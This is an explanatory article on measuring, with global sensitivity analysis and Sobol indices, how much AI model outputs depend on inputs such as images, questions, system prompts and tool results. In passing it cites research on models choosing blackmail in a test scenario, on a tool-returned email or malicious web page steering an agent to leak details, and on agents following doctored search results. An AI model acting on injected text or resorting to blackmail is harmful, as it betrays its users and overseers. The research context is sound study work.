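# Measuring how much AI outputs depend on each input channel with global sensitivity analysis

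## What it means for an output to depend on an input channel

Global sensitivity analysis is a set of statistical methods for measuring how much of the variation in a system's output comes from each of its inputs. Engineers and environmental scientists use it mostly on computer simulations. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, explain it with a model of a river beside a dyke, in which eight uncertain quantities, such as the flow rate and the height of the dyke, determine whether the land floods. The same methods apply to an AI system that draws on several sources at once. Each source, such as a picture, a question, a user's instruction or a web search result, counts as one input channel.

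An answer can be right without showing where it came from. For example, a user shows a photograph of a kitchen to a vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, and asks whether there is a chair in it. The model answers "yes". It may have found the chair in the photograph, or it may have answered "yes" because kitchens usually have chairs. Another user tells an agent, a language model that can call outside tools, to look up the first animal that orbited the Earth. The agent runs a search and reports "Laika". It may have copied the search result or repeated something from its training.

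How accurately a model can answer without the picture depends heavily on the questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four frontier models from 2025 on six visual benchmarks with and without the pictures. Without them, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. That ratio includes lucky guesses. For example, a model that scores 80% on two-option questions would keep 62% of that accuracy by flipping a coin. But guessing does not explain why a small text-only model, which they fine-tuned on chest X-ray questions without the images, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on held-out questions from the same benchmark. On the base questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, open models got 40–69% right with the image and 5–9% without it.

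Even with a ratio of 70–80%, the models may have used the picture when they had it. The ratio shows only that they could have gotten most of their right answers without it. For example, a model may identify a chair from the photograph even if it would have guessed "chair" anyway. Testing whether it used the picture requires changing the picture so that it supports a different answer from the guess.

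Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) made this kind of change to tool results in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, giving 14 models search results in which they had replaced only the part that bore on the answer. All 14 models name Laika without a tool, but several switched to Albert II after reading the doctored results. On questions that the models answered correctly unaided, a plausible false result displaced the right answer 56.4% of the time. An agent that answers "Laika" after reading an accurate search result may therefore only be repeating that result. To test whether an agent weighs a tool's output or simply follows it, *When the Tool Decides* (2026) measures how often the agent's final answer matches the tool's prediction. But an agent and a tool that are both right will agree whatever the agent relied on, so the informative cases are those where the tool is wrong.

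### The model as a function of its channels

Write the channels as X1, X2, …, Xd and the system as a function f:

Y = f(X1, X2, …, Xd)

The value of a channel can be a whole photograph or a page of text. Y, on the other hand, has to be a number, so the analyst picks an output score, a number computed from the model's output. For the chair question an obvious choice is the probability that the model assigns to "yes". (Sampled text differs from run to run even when the inputs stay the same, and that variation needs separate treatment.)

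The output depends on a channel if changing the channel changes the score. The size of the change usually depends on what the other channels contain, so local sensitivity analysis measures it at a single chosen case. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) describes a local measure, the partial derivative at a chosen point. A search result can't be changed by an infinitesimal amount, so the counterpart for an AI system is to swap or remove one channel of one particular input and record how the score changes.

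Global analysis varies all the channels together and summarises the score over the whole range. To do this, the analyst must generally specify a probability distribution over the inputs, as Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) point out in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*. This reference distribution determines how often each picture, question or tool result appears in the analysis.

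Local methods are still far more common. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, examined about 16,500 publications and found that global methods account for roughly a fifth. Local analysis is also the right choice for some purposes, such as explaining why an assistant gave a particular answer about a particular photograph. Global indices, as Sobol′ stressed, are for studying the model rather than one particular solution, so they are suited to finding out what the assistant relies on across many photographs.

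### Dividing the variance

The variance of the score is its average squared distance from its mean. Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) first splits the function into parts and then gives each part its portion of the variance. With two channels the split is

f(X1, X2) = f0 + f1(X1) + f2(X2) + f12(X1, X2)

Here f0 is the mean score over the reference distribution. The value of f1 at a given X1 is the average score over X2 with X1 held fixed, minus f0. f2 is defined the same way with the channels exchanged. The interaction, f12, is what remains of the score after subtracting f0, f1 and f2. It is the output variation that arises only from the combination of the two channels.

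Francom and Nachtsheim get from this to the variance in four steps. Square both sides, subtract the square of f0, take expectations, and use the identity Var(Z) = E(Z²) − E(Z)². The cross terms vanish when one takes expectations, because each part averages to zero over any of its own channels, which makes the parts uncorrelated when the channels are independent. What remains is

Var(Y) = Var(f1) + Var(f2) + Var(f12)

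Dividing through by Var(Y) turns the parts into shares that sum to one. With d channels there are 2^d − 1 such shares, too many to be readable for large d, so analysts usually report two numbers per channel. The first-order index is

Si = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

It is the share of the variance due to channel i on its own, averaged over the others. The total index is

Ti = E[Var(Y | X~i)] / Var(Y)

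where X~i stands for all the channels except i. Suppose someone already knows the value of every other channel. The total index is the share of the variance that they should still expect to face. It equals the first-order index plus every interaction in which channel i takes part. With two channels the interaction share is simply 1 − S1 − S2. An interaction counts towards the total index of each channel involved, so the total indices sum to more than one whenever there is any interaction.

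Both the first-order and total indices need reporting because an output can depend on an input whose first-order index is zero. Suppose half the pictures contain a cat, half the questions are "Is there a cat?" and the other half are "Is the picture free of cats?" A model that reads every picture perfectly answers "yes" half the time whether or not there is a cat, so the first-order index of the image is zero. The question's first-order index is zero for the same reason. All the variance comes from the interaction between image and question, so both total indices are 1. Sobol′ made the general point that ranking inputs by their first-order indices is not enough when those indices sum to much less than one.

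A total index of zero means that the score does not depend on the channel, at least over the values in the analysis. For a small but nonzero total index, Sobol′ bounded the error that results from fixing the channel at a randomly drawn value. The mean squared error, as a fraction of the score's variance, is never smaller than the total index, and with probability of at least one half it is less than three times the total index.

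This analysis makes the standard assumption that the channels are independent under the reference distribution, meaning that which question comes up has nothing to do with which picture does. Real users ask about the picture they are looking at, so an analyst often has to impose independence by pairing pictures and questions at random. If the channels can't be made independent, the analyst needs other indices. The score must also have finite variance. A probability always does, because it lies between 0 and 1, but log-odds may not, because they are unbounded as a model approaches certainty. The analyst also has to choose the reference distribution, since no formula supplies it.

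### Where the methods come from

Global sensitivity analysis draws on older statistical work. Tarantola and colleagues begin their timeline in 1905 with Karl Pearson's correlation ratio, which has the same formula as the first-order index. They then list Ronald Fisher's experimental designs of the 1920s and 1930s and Efron and Stein's 1981 variance decomposition, which built on Hoeffding's 1948 work.

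Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved a decomposition theorem and gave an algorithm that uses random samples to estimate a function's sensitivity to any group of its variables. In 2001 he called the indices "more or less evident" and the algorithm the main breakthrough. The algorithm needs only the function's values, so it works on a model whose internals the analyst can't see. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed a coarser method for simulations with many inputs. It uses randomised designs that change one input at a time and collects the resulting changes in the output, which he called elementary effects. Homma and Saltelli (1996) introduced the total index in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*.

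Machine learning adopted this vocabulary late. *Position Paper* (2023) argues that existing methods for interpreting machine-learning models are already a form of sensitivity analysis. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies the approach to language models, splitting the variance in whether answers are correct into parts due to the difficulty of the test item, the wording of the prompt and the randomness of the run. Variance can be divided among input channels in the same way, although items and wordings are not channels in the sense used here.

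### A worked example

Return to the chair. The picture either contains the object or does not. The question is either neutral ("Is there a chair?") or leading ("There's a chair by the window, isn't there?"). Let the four combinations be equally likely, and let the score be the probability of "yes". The numbers are invented:

| | Neutral question | Leading question | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
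| Object present | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| Object absent | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.375 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The mean f0 is 0.65. The four scores, read along the rows, differ from the mean by 0.25, 0.30, −0.55 and 0. The variance is the average of the squares of these differences, 0.11375.

The row averages, which show the image's effect, lie 0.275 above and below the mean. The image contributes 0.275² = 0.075625, or 0.665 of the variance. The column averages, which show the question's effect, lie 0.15 above and below the mean, so the question contributes 0.15² = 0.0225, or 0.198 of the variance. The remaining 0.015625 is the interaction, with a share of 0.137. The individual cells confirm this. With the object present and a neutral question, adding the image's part and the question's part to the mean predicts 0.65 + 0.275 − 0.15 = 0.775. The actual score is 0.90, so the interaction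 part is 0.125, and 0.125² = 0.015625. The interaction part has the same size in the other cells, but its sign varies.

The total index of the image is therefore 0.665 + 0.137 = 0.802, and that of the question is 0.335. The formula for the total index gives the same value for the question. When the image contains the object, the question moves the score only between 0.90 and 0.95, a variance of 0.000625. When the object is absent, the question moves the score between 0.10 and 0.65, a variance of 0.075625. The average of these two variances is 0.038125, which is 0.335 of the total variance, 0.11375.

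A local analysis could miss the question's large effect in this example. If it starts from a picture with a chair and a neutral question, switching to the leading question adds only 0.05, so the question appears to have little effect. The same switch adds 0.55 when the picture has no chair.

Real models show a similar pattern, although published experiments seldom fill all four cells. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked models whether present objects and plausible but absent objects were in the picture. They also asked about attributes of the absent objects, such as colour, which presupposes that the object is there. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, was right 92.5% of the time on present objects and 86.8% on plausible absent ones, but it rejected the false presupposition only 59.3% of the time. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), average accuracy was 97.36%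 on plain questions about visible objects and 72.76% on questions with a false premise. Khayatan and colleagues did not ask presupposing questions about present objects, so their results can't show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the question alone and how much from its combination with the picture.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) filled all four cells in *HumanVQA*, but with human participants. Participants saw a picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before the picture or only after it. With 80 milliseconds of viewing, accuracy was 66.9% when the question came afterwards and 68.7% when it came first. With unlimited viewing, accuracy was 75.8% and 81.0%, respectively. By the same arithmetic, viewing time accounts for 0.88 of the variance in these four averages, question order for 0.10 and their interaction for 0.02.

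### Variation, level and the choice of distribution

Sensitivity indices divide up the variation in the score, not its average level. In the chair example, the shares describe variation around the mean of 0.65, and the mean itself is not attributed to any channel. Lowering all four probabilities by 0.10 would leave every share unchanged. The indices can therefore miss a text prior, which is a model's tendency to give a certain answer based on the question and its training, whatever the image shows. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a high rate of "yes" answers even with no visual input. If such a tendency raises all the scores equally, it changes only the mean, f0, and does not affect any index.

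For the same reason, a channel that never changes scores zero. A developer's standing instructions may govern everything an agent does, but if they are identical in every run, both of their indices are zero. A fixed channel can still change the other channels' indices. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) found that answers depended less on the image once the context supplied the relevant attributes as text. If a caption with those attributes came before every question as a fixed part of the set-up, the image would probably affect the score less, and no index would show that the caption was the reason.

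The shares also depend on the reference distribution. If the four probabilities in the chair example stay the same but only one picture in ten contains the object, the image's first-order index falls from 0.665 to 0.286, the question's rises from 0.198 to 0.655, and the interaction drops to 0.059. The shares change even though the model is the same, because most pictures now lack the object, and a leading question raises the score most on those pictures.

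Biologists had this argument over heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. *Diversity and its causes* recounts Richard Lewontin's objection that this share depends on which genotypes and environments the sampled population contains, so nobody can infer causes directly from it. Researchers therefore have to choose between a uniform distribution, one that suits their interests, and the one found in nature. Analysts of AI systems face a similar choice. With the numbers above, the image is the main channel when half the pictures contain the object, but the question becomes the main channel when most pictures lack it.

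## Choosing the channels and what replaces them

The chair example had two obvious channels, the picture and the question. An agent's input is harder to divide. It may contain a developer's standing instructions, a user's request, earlier turns of the conversation and the results of several tool calls. The analyst has to decide which of these to treat as one channel and which to split, and then what to replace a channel's content with when varying it. Either decision can change the indices even if the model stays the same.

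### Dividing the input

The simplest way to divide the input into channels is by source. Each message then belongs to one channel, and a script can swap or remove it without anyone interpreting it.

Analysts can also group text by how much authority it has. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) above the user, the user above the conversation history, and the history above tool responses. This grouping suits analysts who want to know how much untrusted text can influence an agent. Because these labels allow only a few levels, *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) assigns authority to each instruction instead of each message, so a single message can contain several channels.

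Dividing the input by meaning also splits individual messages. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* separates each message into an instruction part and a data part. In its example, the system prompt forbids an agent from sharing project details outside the organisation, and the agent then reads an email through a tool. One version of the email contains only data, while another implies that the agent should share the details. If the whole email is one channel, its sensitivity index can't distinguish an agent that used the email's facts from one that obeyed the sender. Splitting the email into two channels would distinguish them, but someone has to decide which words are instructions, and that depends on context.

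Each source also has a position in the prompt. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) puts the operator's instruction in several layouts, including one where it appears in an ordinary user message under a line that labels it as the operator's. If the system prompt always comes first, its sensitivity index describes instructions in that position, and the same instructions may matter less elsewhere. An analyst can test this by making position a separate channel.

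For tools, it matters whether the channel is the tool or its result. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), a study of an agent that writes database queries, points out that scoring an agent with and without a tool assumes the rest of its environment stays the same. But the tool may be the agent's only access to information that its other steps need. Swapping one result for another leaves that access in place, so it better tests whether the agent relies on what the tool returned.

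A channel that is too coarse hides the interactions between the inputs it contains. If we merge the picture and the question from the earlier cat example into a single "user message" channel, that channel's first-order index is 1, which is correct but no longer shows that the answer depended on the combination of the two.

Splitting channels too finely causes a different problem. Suppose a search result states a fact in two sentences, and the agent answers correctly if it reads either of them. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and each sentence is independently kept or deleted with equal probability. The four possible combinations score 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each sentence has a first-order index of one third, and the remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction. Deleting either sentence alone from the full result never changes the answer, but deleting both always does.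 An analyst who tested only single deletions would wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the search result.

Dividing the input into smaller channels also takes more computation. Twenty sentences that can each be present or absent give 2^20 (1,048,576) combinations. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) limits the computation by scoring large units such as paragraphs first, then working down to sentences, phrases and words. Changing small units also often leaves unnatural text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the example of replacing only "Palm" in the name of a Florida city, which produces the name of a city that doesn't exist. Its software therefore lets users define the units themselves, such as a whole name or a whole sentence.

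The best unit size can depend on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared sentences with words as units for tracing an agent's outputs back to earlier text. Sentences generally worked better with averaged attention weights, because a single function word can receive a very high weight. Words worked better with another method, AttnTrace. Neither method estimates variance shares, so these results don't show which unit to use for Sobol indices, but they are a reason to check whether a conclusion holds under a different split.

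### One case or many

The question "How much does the answer depend on the picture?" can be about one case or a population of cases. For one case, meaning one photograph with one question, the analyst replaces each channel and records what happens to the answer. For a population, the analyst draws photographs and questions from a large set and asks what accounts for the differences between the answers. Both analyses can vary all the channels together, so both can use Sobol indices, but their reference distributions differ. The distribution covers the original channels and their replacements in the first analysis, and the cases themselves in the second.

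Suppose a model is asked a neutral question about two photographs, one with a chair and one without. As before, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Suppose it gives 0.50 for a blank image. Replacing the photograph of the chair with the blank lowers the probability by 0.40, and replacing the other raises it by 0.40. The average change is zero, although the model followed the picture both times. To avoid this cancellation, an analyst has to square the changes before averaging them. An analysis across the two photographs doesn't use the blank, and compares 0.90 with 0.10 directly, a difference of 0.80, which is twice the size of either change.

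Averaging the indices of many single cases doesn't give the population index either. Suppose the image accounts for 0.9 of the variance around one case and 0.1 around another, so the average is 0.5. If the score barely moves in the first case (a variance of 0.0001) and moves a lot in the second (0.09), the image accounts for only 0.10 of the two variances combined. A population analysis also counts the differences between the two cases, which neither single-case analysis includes.

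Running the single-case analysis on each case in a population sample and reporting the spread is often more informative than reporting one population figure. The spread would show, for example, that a model's answers don't depend on the picture for a tenth of the questions.

### How the mix of cases changes the shares

In the previous section's two-by-two example, the question's first-order index rose from 0.198 to 0.655 when the proportion of pictures containing the object fell from 50% to 10%. We now raise that proportion to 90% and keep the model's four probabilities the same.

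The leading question raises the score by 0.05 when the object is present and by 0.55 when it is absent. Its average effect is therefore 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10. The average scores for the two wordings lie 0.05 above and below the mean, so the question contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance. The image contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.027225, and the interaction contributes 0.005625. The total variance is 0.03535, and the question's share of it is 0.071.

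| Pictures with the object | Image, first-order | Question, first-order | Interaction | Question, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.286 | 0.655 | 0.059 | 0.714 |
| 50% | 0.665 | 0.198 | 0.137 | 0.335 |
| 90% | 0.770 | 0.071 | 0.159 | 0.230 |

The image contributes the same variance, 0.027225, in the top and bottom rows, but its share rises from 0.286 to 0.770 because the question contributes much less when most pictures contain the object.

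*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the input distributions changed the order of the indices, and it offers a way to measure how robust the indices are to such changes. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) adapts the method to changes in each input's distribution separately. When there are only a few combinations, as here, the analyst can recompute the shares with other weights without calling the model again, so there is little reason to report only one mix.

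### Replacement rules

The analyst chooses the replacement rule separately from the index. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes this separation for methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input, and tests 80 methods that combine different removal rules with different ways of summarising the effects. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of replacement. To replace a photograph, the analyst could use the same grey image every time (a baseline), a random photograph from the whole set (the marginal distribution), or a random photograph from those that would plausibly accompany the question (the conditional distribution). The conditional distribution is the most natural but the hardest to estimate.

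Removing a channel tests whether the model can do the task without it, but also changes the form of the input. For example, a model that receives "Is there a chair in this picture?" without a picture may answer that it can't see a picture, which doesn't show how it uses pictures.

When the input is text, the way words are removed affects the result. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five ways of removing the same random words from the inputs of classifiers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell least when the model's attention to the words was blocked or the words were replaced with a special mask token. Deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention, and setting their internal representations to zero lowered it by up to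 10.45 points more than using the mask token. Both models were originally trained with mask tokens, so this ranking may not hold for a chat model.

Hase and colleagues took a larger loss of accuracy as a sign that the input was further from anything the model had seen. The results for their fifth rule make that interpretation risky. This rule filled the gaps with plausible words from a language model, and it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule. Plausible words can lower accuracy because they are misleading evidence as well as because they make the input unfamiliar, and we can't distinguish these causes from accuracy alone.

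**Blanks and noise** remove a channel's content but keep its place in the input. They test whether the content matters, provided the model treats a blank as missing information, which it often doesn't. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, then switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer on intact and blanked inputs. More natural replacements helped only inconsistently.

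Blanking a whole photograph removes the evidence, so the answers should shift even if the blank has no effect of its own. A useful control blanks only the parts that don't bear on the question. If the answers still change, the blank itself is affecting them. Sridhar and colleagues reduced this bias by fitting a linear correction to the model's raw output scores, but many commercial models don't provide these scores.

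Random noise can be a worse replacement than a blank. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the subject of a prompt, either with random noise or with a swap such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", and then looked for the internal components that could restore the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise, and in another task the two methods identified different components. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swaps gave the sharper peaks. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar disagreement for images. One possible reason is that unnatural internal states can activate pathways that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes.

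**Blurring** removes detail gradually, so it tests how much detail the answer needs. Heavily blurred photographs are unusual inputs, unlike slightly blurred ones. A low index under blurring can occur even if the model uses the picture, because an object such as a chair may still be recognisable.

**Paraphrasing** changes the wording and keeps the meaning, so if the score changes, the model is sensitive to something that shouldn't matter. Models are often sensitive in this way, even to formatting and small spelling errors, as *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) recounts. A question's index under paraphrasing can therefore be high because the model is fragile or low because the model reads the question reliably, but in neither case does it measure how much the answer depends on what the question asks. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt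 Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, that small changes to a prompt can greatly alter how its words combine inside a model even when the output stays the same.

**Swapping** in the same channel from another case tests whether the answer follows the content. The main advantage of this rule is that each photograph or tool result is natural on its own. The combination may not be, as when a question about the colour of a bus is paired with a photograph of a kitchen.

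In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show how much a replacement's fit with its context can matter. They inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt, into the written reasoning of models in a scenario where they could resort to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or the same model's other runs hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects. Even sentences from the same model's other runs left the surrounding reasoning unchanged 27.6% of the time, against 11.4% for the newly generated ones. Text that doesn't fit can have little effect on a model's output, so a random swap may understate how much the output depends on a channel.

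The donor, the case that supplies the replacement, also determines what a swap tests. Replacing a kitchen that has a chair with another kitchen that has one should not change the answer. The doctored search results in the previous section were a very narrow swap because only the part relevant to the answer changed.

### Swapping against zeroing inside a model

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) applies two replacement rules to the same target and puts both on a Sobol-style scale. Its method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, studies a model's internal components, not its input channels. In language models such as GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP block, which processes it at each word. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers and so 24 blocks. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and 56 blocks.

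The output score Y is the model's raw score (logit) for the correct next word minus its raw score for a wrong alternative. For each prompt A, the method picks a donor prompt B from A's ten nearest neighbours, judged by Y and by how strongly each layer contributes to the answer. It then runs prompt A twice for each block g. One run replaces the block's output at the final position with its output on prompt B. The other replaces it with zeros. The two indices are

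ST_swap(g) = E[(Y_A − Y_swap,g)²] / (2 Var(Y_A))

ST_zero(g) = E[(Y_A − Y_zero,g)²] / (2 Var(Y_A))

and their difference is δ(g) = ST_swap(g) − ST_zero(g). The 2 is there because two independent draws differ, on average, by a squared amount equal to twice the variance. With independent inputs and a true redraw of one of them, the swap formula gives exactly that input's total index. Guo and colleagues interpret a positive δ as a sign that the block carries content, since wrong content does more damage than none. They interpret a negative δ as a sign that the computation needs the block's output to be there, whatever it contains.

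Each of the three tasks had 500 matched pairs. In factual recall, GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". Replacing the output of the first MLP block with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th among the predicted words. Across all pairs, this block had a swap index of 0.181 and ranked first of 24. It ranked 9th, 11th and 13th on three standard importance scores.

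A further experiment tested which content mattered. When the donor had a different subject and a different relation (such as "is a citizen of"), the block's swap index was 0.214. Keeping the subject the same lowered the index only to 0.172, but keeping the relation the same lowered it to 0.081. In a late attention block, keeping the subject the same had the larger effect, lowering the index from 0.067 to 0.014. So the early block seems to carry the relation and the late one the subject.

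The roles depend on both the task and the model. When the model had to work out who received something in a sentence, δ was −0.122 for the early block and +0.446 for the late attention block. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention block had the largest swap index, but its δ was strongly negative, so it isn't a content channel by the method's criterion. That model's first MLP block had a positive δ, with a swap index 5.37 times its zero index.

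Swapping has a built-in advantage over zeroing in this comparison. If a block's output varies around zero and the score responds to it linearly, the swap index is twice the zero index, because a swap replaces one random draw with another while zeroing only removes one. In the simulations in *Beyond Importance*, the swap and zero indices were 1.035 and 0.501 respectively when the block's output had no fixed component. The early block's ratio in GPT-2 small was 2.31, which is not far above the 2 expected from arithmetic alone. Guo and colleagues also tried replacing the block's output with its average instead of zeros, and the difference stayed positive. This check could hardly have failed, because the same arithmetic makes the difference positive for any block with a roughly linear effect.

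The early block also ranked first when they replaced its output with the average. Its low rank under the standard scores may therefore be due as much to how changes are scored as to whether outputs are swapped or deleted. For zeroing, their pruning test ranks blocks by the average drop in Y, so rises and falls cancel, as in the two photographs above, whereas the indices square each change before averaging. In that test, the model was right 70.0% of the time when they kept only the two blocks with the highest swap indices, and 57.4% when they kept the top two under zeroing. With four blocks, the zeroing ranking did better, with 78.0% against 75.4%.

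A true total index can't exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat an estimate above 1 as a warning that the replacement has taken the model outside its normal range, or that the estimate is too noisy. In GPT-2 small, the estimate exceeded 1 for 3 of the 72 combinations of block and task, none of them in factual recall. One of the three was the first MLP block in a task that involved continuing a repeated pattern. In one example from that task, a swap moved the correct word from 1st to 3,408th in the model's ranking.

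An index below 1 is weak reassurance, however. A replacement that lowered every score by one standard deviation, whatever its content, would have an index of only 0.5. The shift would have to exceed 1.41 standard deviations to push the index above 1. In factual recall, even replacing the early block's output with random noise gave an index of 0.101.

These rankings don't show whether a model relies more on an image or a question, but much of the design also works for input channels. An analyst can apply two replacement rules to the same channel, divide both results by the same variance, and treat any index above 1 as a fault in the set-up. The analyst can also choose donors in the same way. For a photograph of a kitchen with a chair, one donor could be a kitchen without a chair and another, swapped in separately, an office with a chair. If the answer to "Is there a chair?" changes only with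 the kitchen without a chair, the model is responding to the chair rather than the room.

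## Scoring text outputs and separating out random variation

The chair example used the probability of "yes" as its output score. Scoring the same answers differently can change the indices, even if the model and the channels stay the same. The table applies four scoring methods to that example, in which the model answers "yes" with probability 0.90, 0.95, 0.10 or 0.65.

| Output score | Image, first-order | Question, first-order | Interaction |
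| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.665 | 0.198 | 0.137 |
| Log-odds of "yes" | 0.727 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| 1 if "yes" is the likelier answer, otherwise 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.371 | 0.258 | 0.371 |

The image's share ranges from a third to almost three quarters. Switching from probabilities to log-odds also halves the interaction, so part of an interaction can come from the choice of scale.

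### What each score hides

The log-odds of an answer with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They stretch differences near 0 and 1, so a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 counts about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91. A channel can therefore have a high index because it makes a confident model slightly more confident, a change no user would notice. Scoring with probabilities has the opposite problem, because it hides such changes almost completely.

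Both scores need a fixed answer, but a model can word the same answer in many ways. If replacing the picture with a blank one moves probability from "Yes" to "Yes, there is", the score for "Yes" falls although the answer is the same. Tool calls are even harder to score because the probability of a whole call is the product of all its tokens' probabilities, so an email with a slightly different subject line counts as a different call. It is often better to score only the part that matters, such as the choice of tool or the recipient.

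A logit margin, as used in the experiments on swapping and zeroing, is the raw score of one answer minus the raw score of an alternative. It leaves out every other answer, so it stays the same if a blank picture moves equal proportions of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to "I can't tell". A single raw score is worse because it can change without affecting any probability, if every token's raw score shifts by the same amount. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* applied an analysis of variance to the next token's raw score and found that the prompt template explained more of the variance than the question did in 9 of 11 small models. Some of that variance may come from a shift common to all tokens, which a margin would have cancelled.

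Task success is easy to understand, but it often fails to measure how much the answer depends on each channel. Suppose the right answer changes with the picture. A model that reads every picture perfectly always scores 1, so the score has no variance to divide among the channels, even though the model's answers depend completely on the picture. Success rates are useful for finding which channels cause failures, but an analyst who wants to know what the answer depends on should score the same fixed answer across all inputs.

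For an agent, a success score also leaves out how the agent reached the result. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks with simulated tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between repeated runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. The final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time, so a score based on exact wording would mostly measure random variation. Unstable tool sequences predicted failure, but differences in arguments did not. An analyst studying whether a malicious web page can redirect an email still has to score the arguments, because a new recipient changes an argument and not the sequence of tools.

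A judge, usually another language model, can grade any text, but its grades also reflect its own biases. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges graded 141 responses for safety. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the estimated average grade, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%.

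If a single judge is equally strict with every answer, only the mean score changes, which is harmless, but a judge that prefers particular kinds of answer can distort a channel's measured effect. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.35 between the length of an idea and its automated originality score. With such a judge, a channel that only makes answers longer could seem to make them more original. Grading each answer several times doesn't help, because these effects are consistent across runs of the same model and prompt (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026). Using several different judges can help.

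Another option is to convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and use its distance from a reference answer as the score. This distance doesn't show the direction of the change, so two answers that contradict each other can get the same score.

### Indices for vectors and other kinds of output

The analyst can avoid the reference answer by treating the whole embedding as the output. *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs* (2013) defines the first-order index of a vector output as

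Si = Tr(Ci) / Tr(Σ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the output, and Ci is the covariance matrix of the part due to channel i alone. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which are the variances of the components. The formula therefore divides the variance due to channel i, summed across all components, by the total variance.

As with a single number, the shares of all channels and combinations sum to one. Rotating the vectors doesn't change the shares, which is useful because the individual axes of an embedding usually have no meaning. The total index of channel i is the average squared distance between the embeddings of two outputs whose inputs differ only in a fresh draw of channel i, divided by 2Tr(Σ).

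The components that vary most dominate the result. Suppose one component reflects the tone of the answer and has a variance of 0.9, none of it due to the image, while another reflects the content and has a variance of 0.1, 80% of it due to the image. The image's index is only 0.08. *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs* (2013) also defines a version with a weight matrix. This would let the analyst give content more weight, but the analyst would have to justify the weights.

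Some outputs, such as sequences of tool calls, have no natural vector form. For these, the analyst can choose a kernel, a function k(y, y′) that measures how similar two outputs are. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) builds indices from the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance between probability distributions. With independent channels, the first-order index works out as

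Si = (E[k(Y, Yi)] − E[k(Y, Y′)]) / (E[k(Y, Y)] − E[k(Y, Y′)])

Yi is the output of a second input that shares only channel i with the first, and Y′ is the output of an input that shares no channels with the first. The index measures how much more similar two outputs are when their inputs share channel i. If the outputs are numbers and the kernel multiplies them, the formula gives the ordinary Sobol index.

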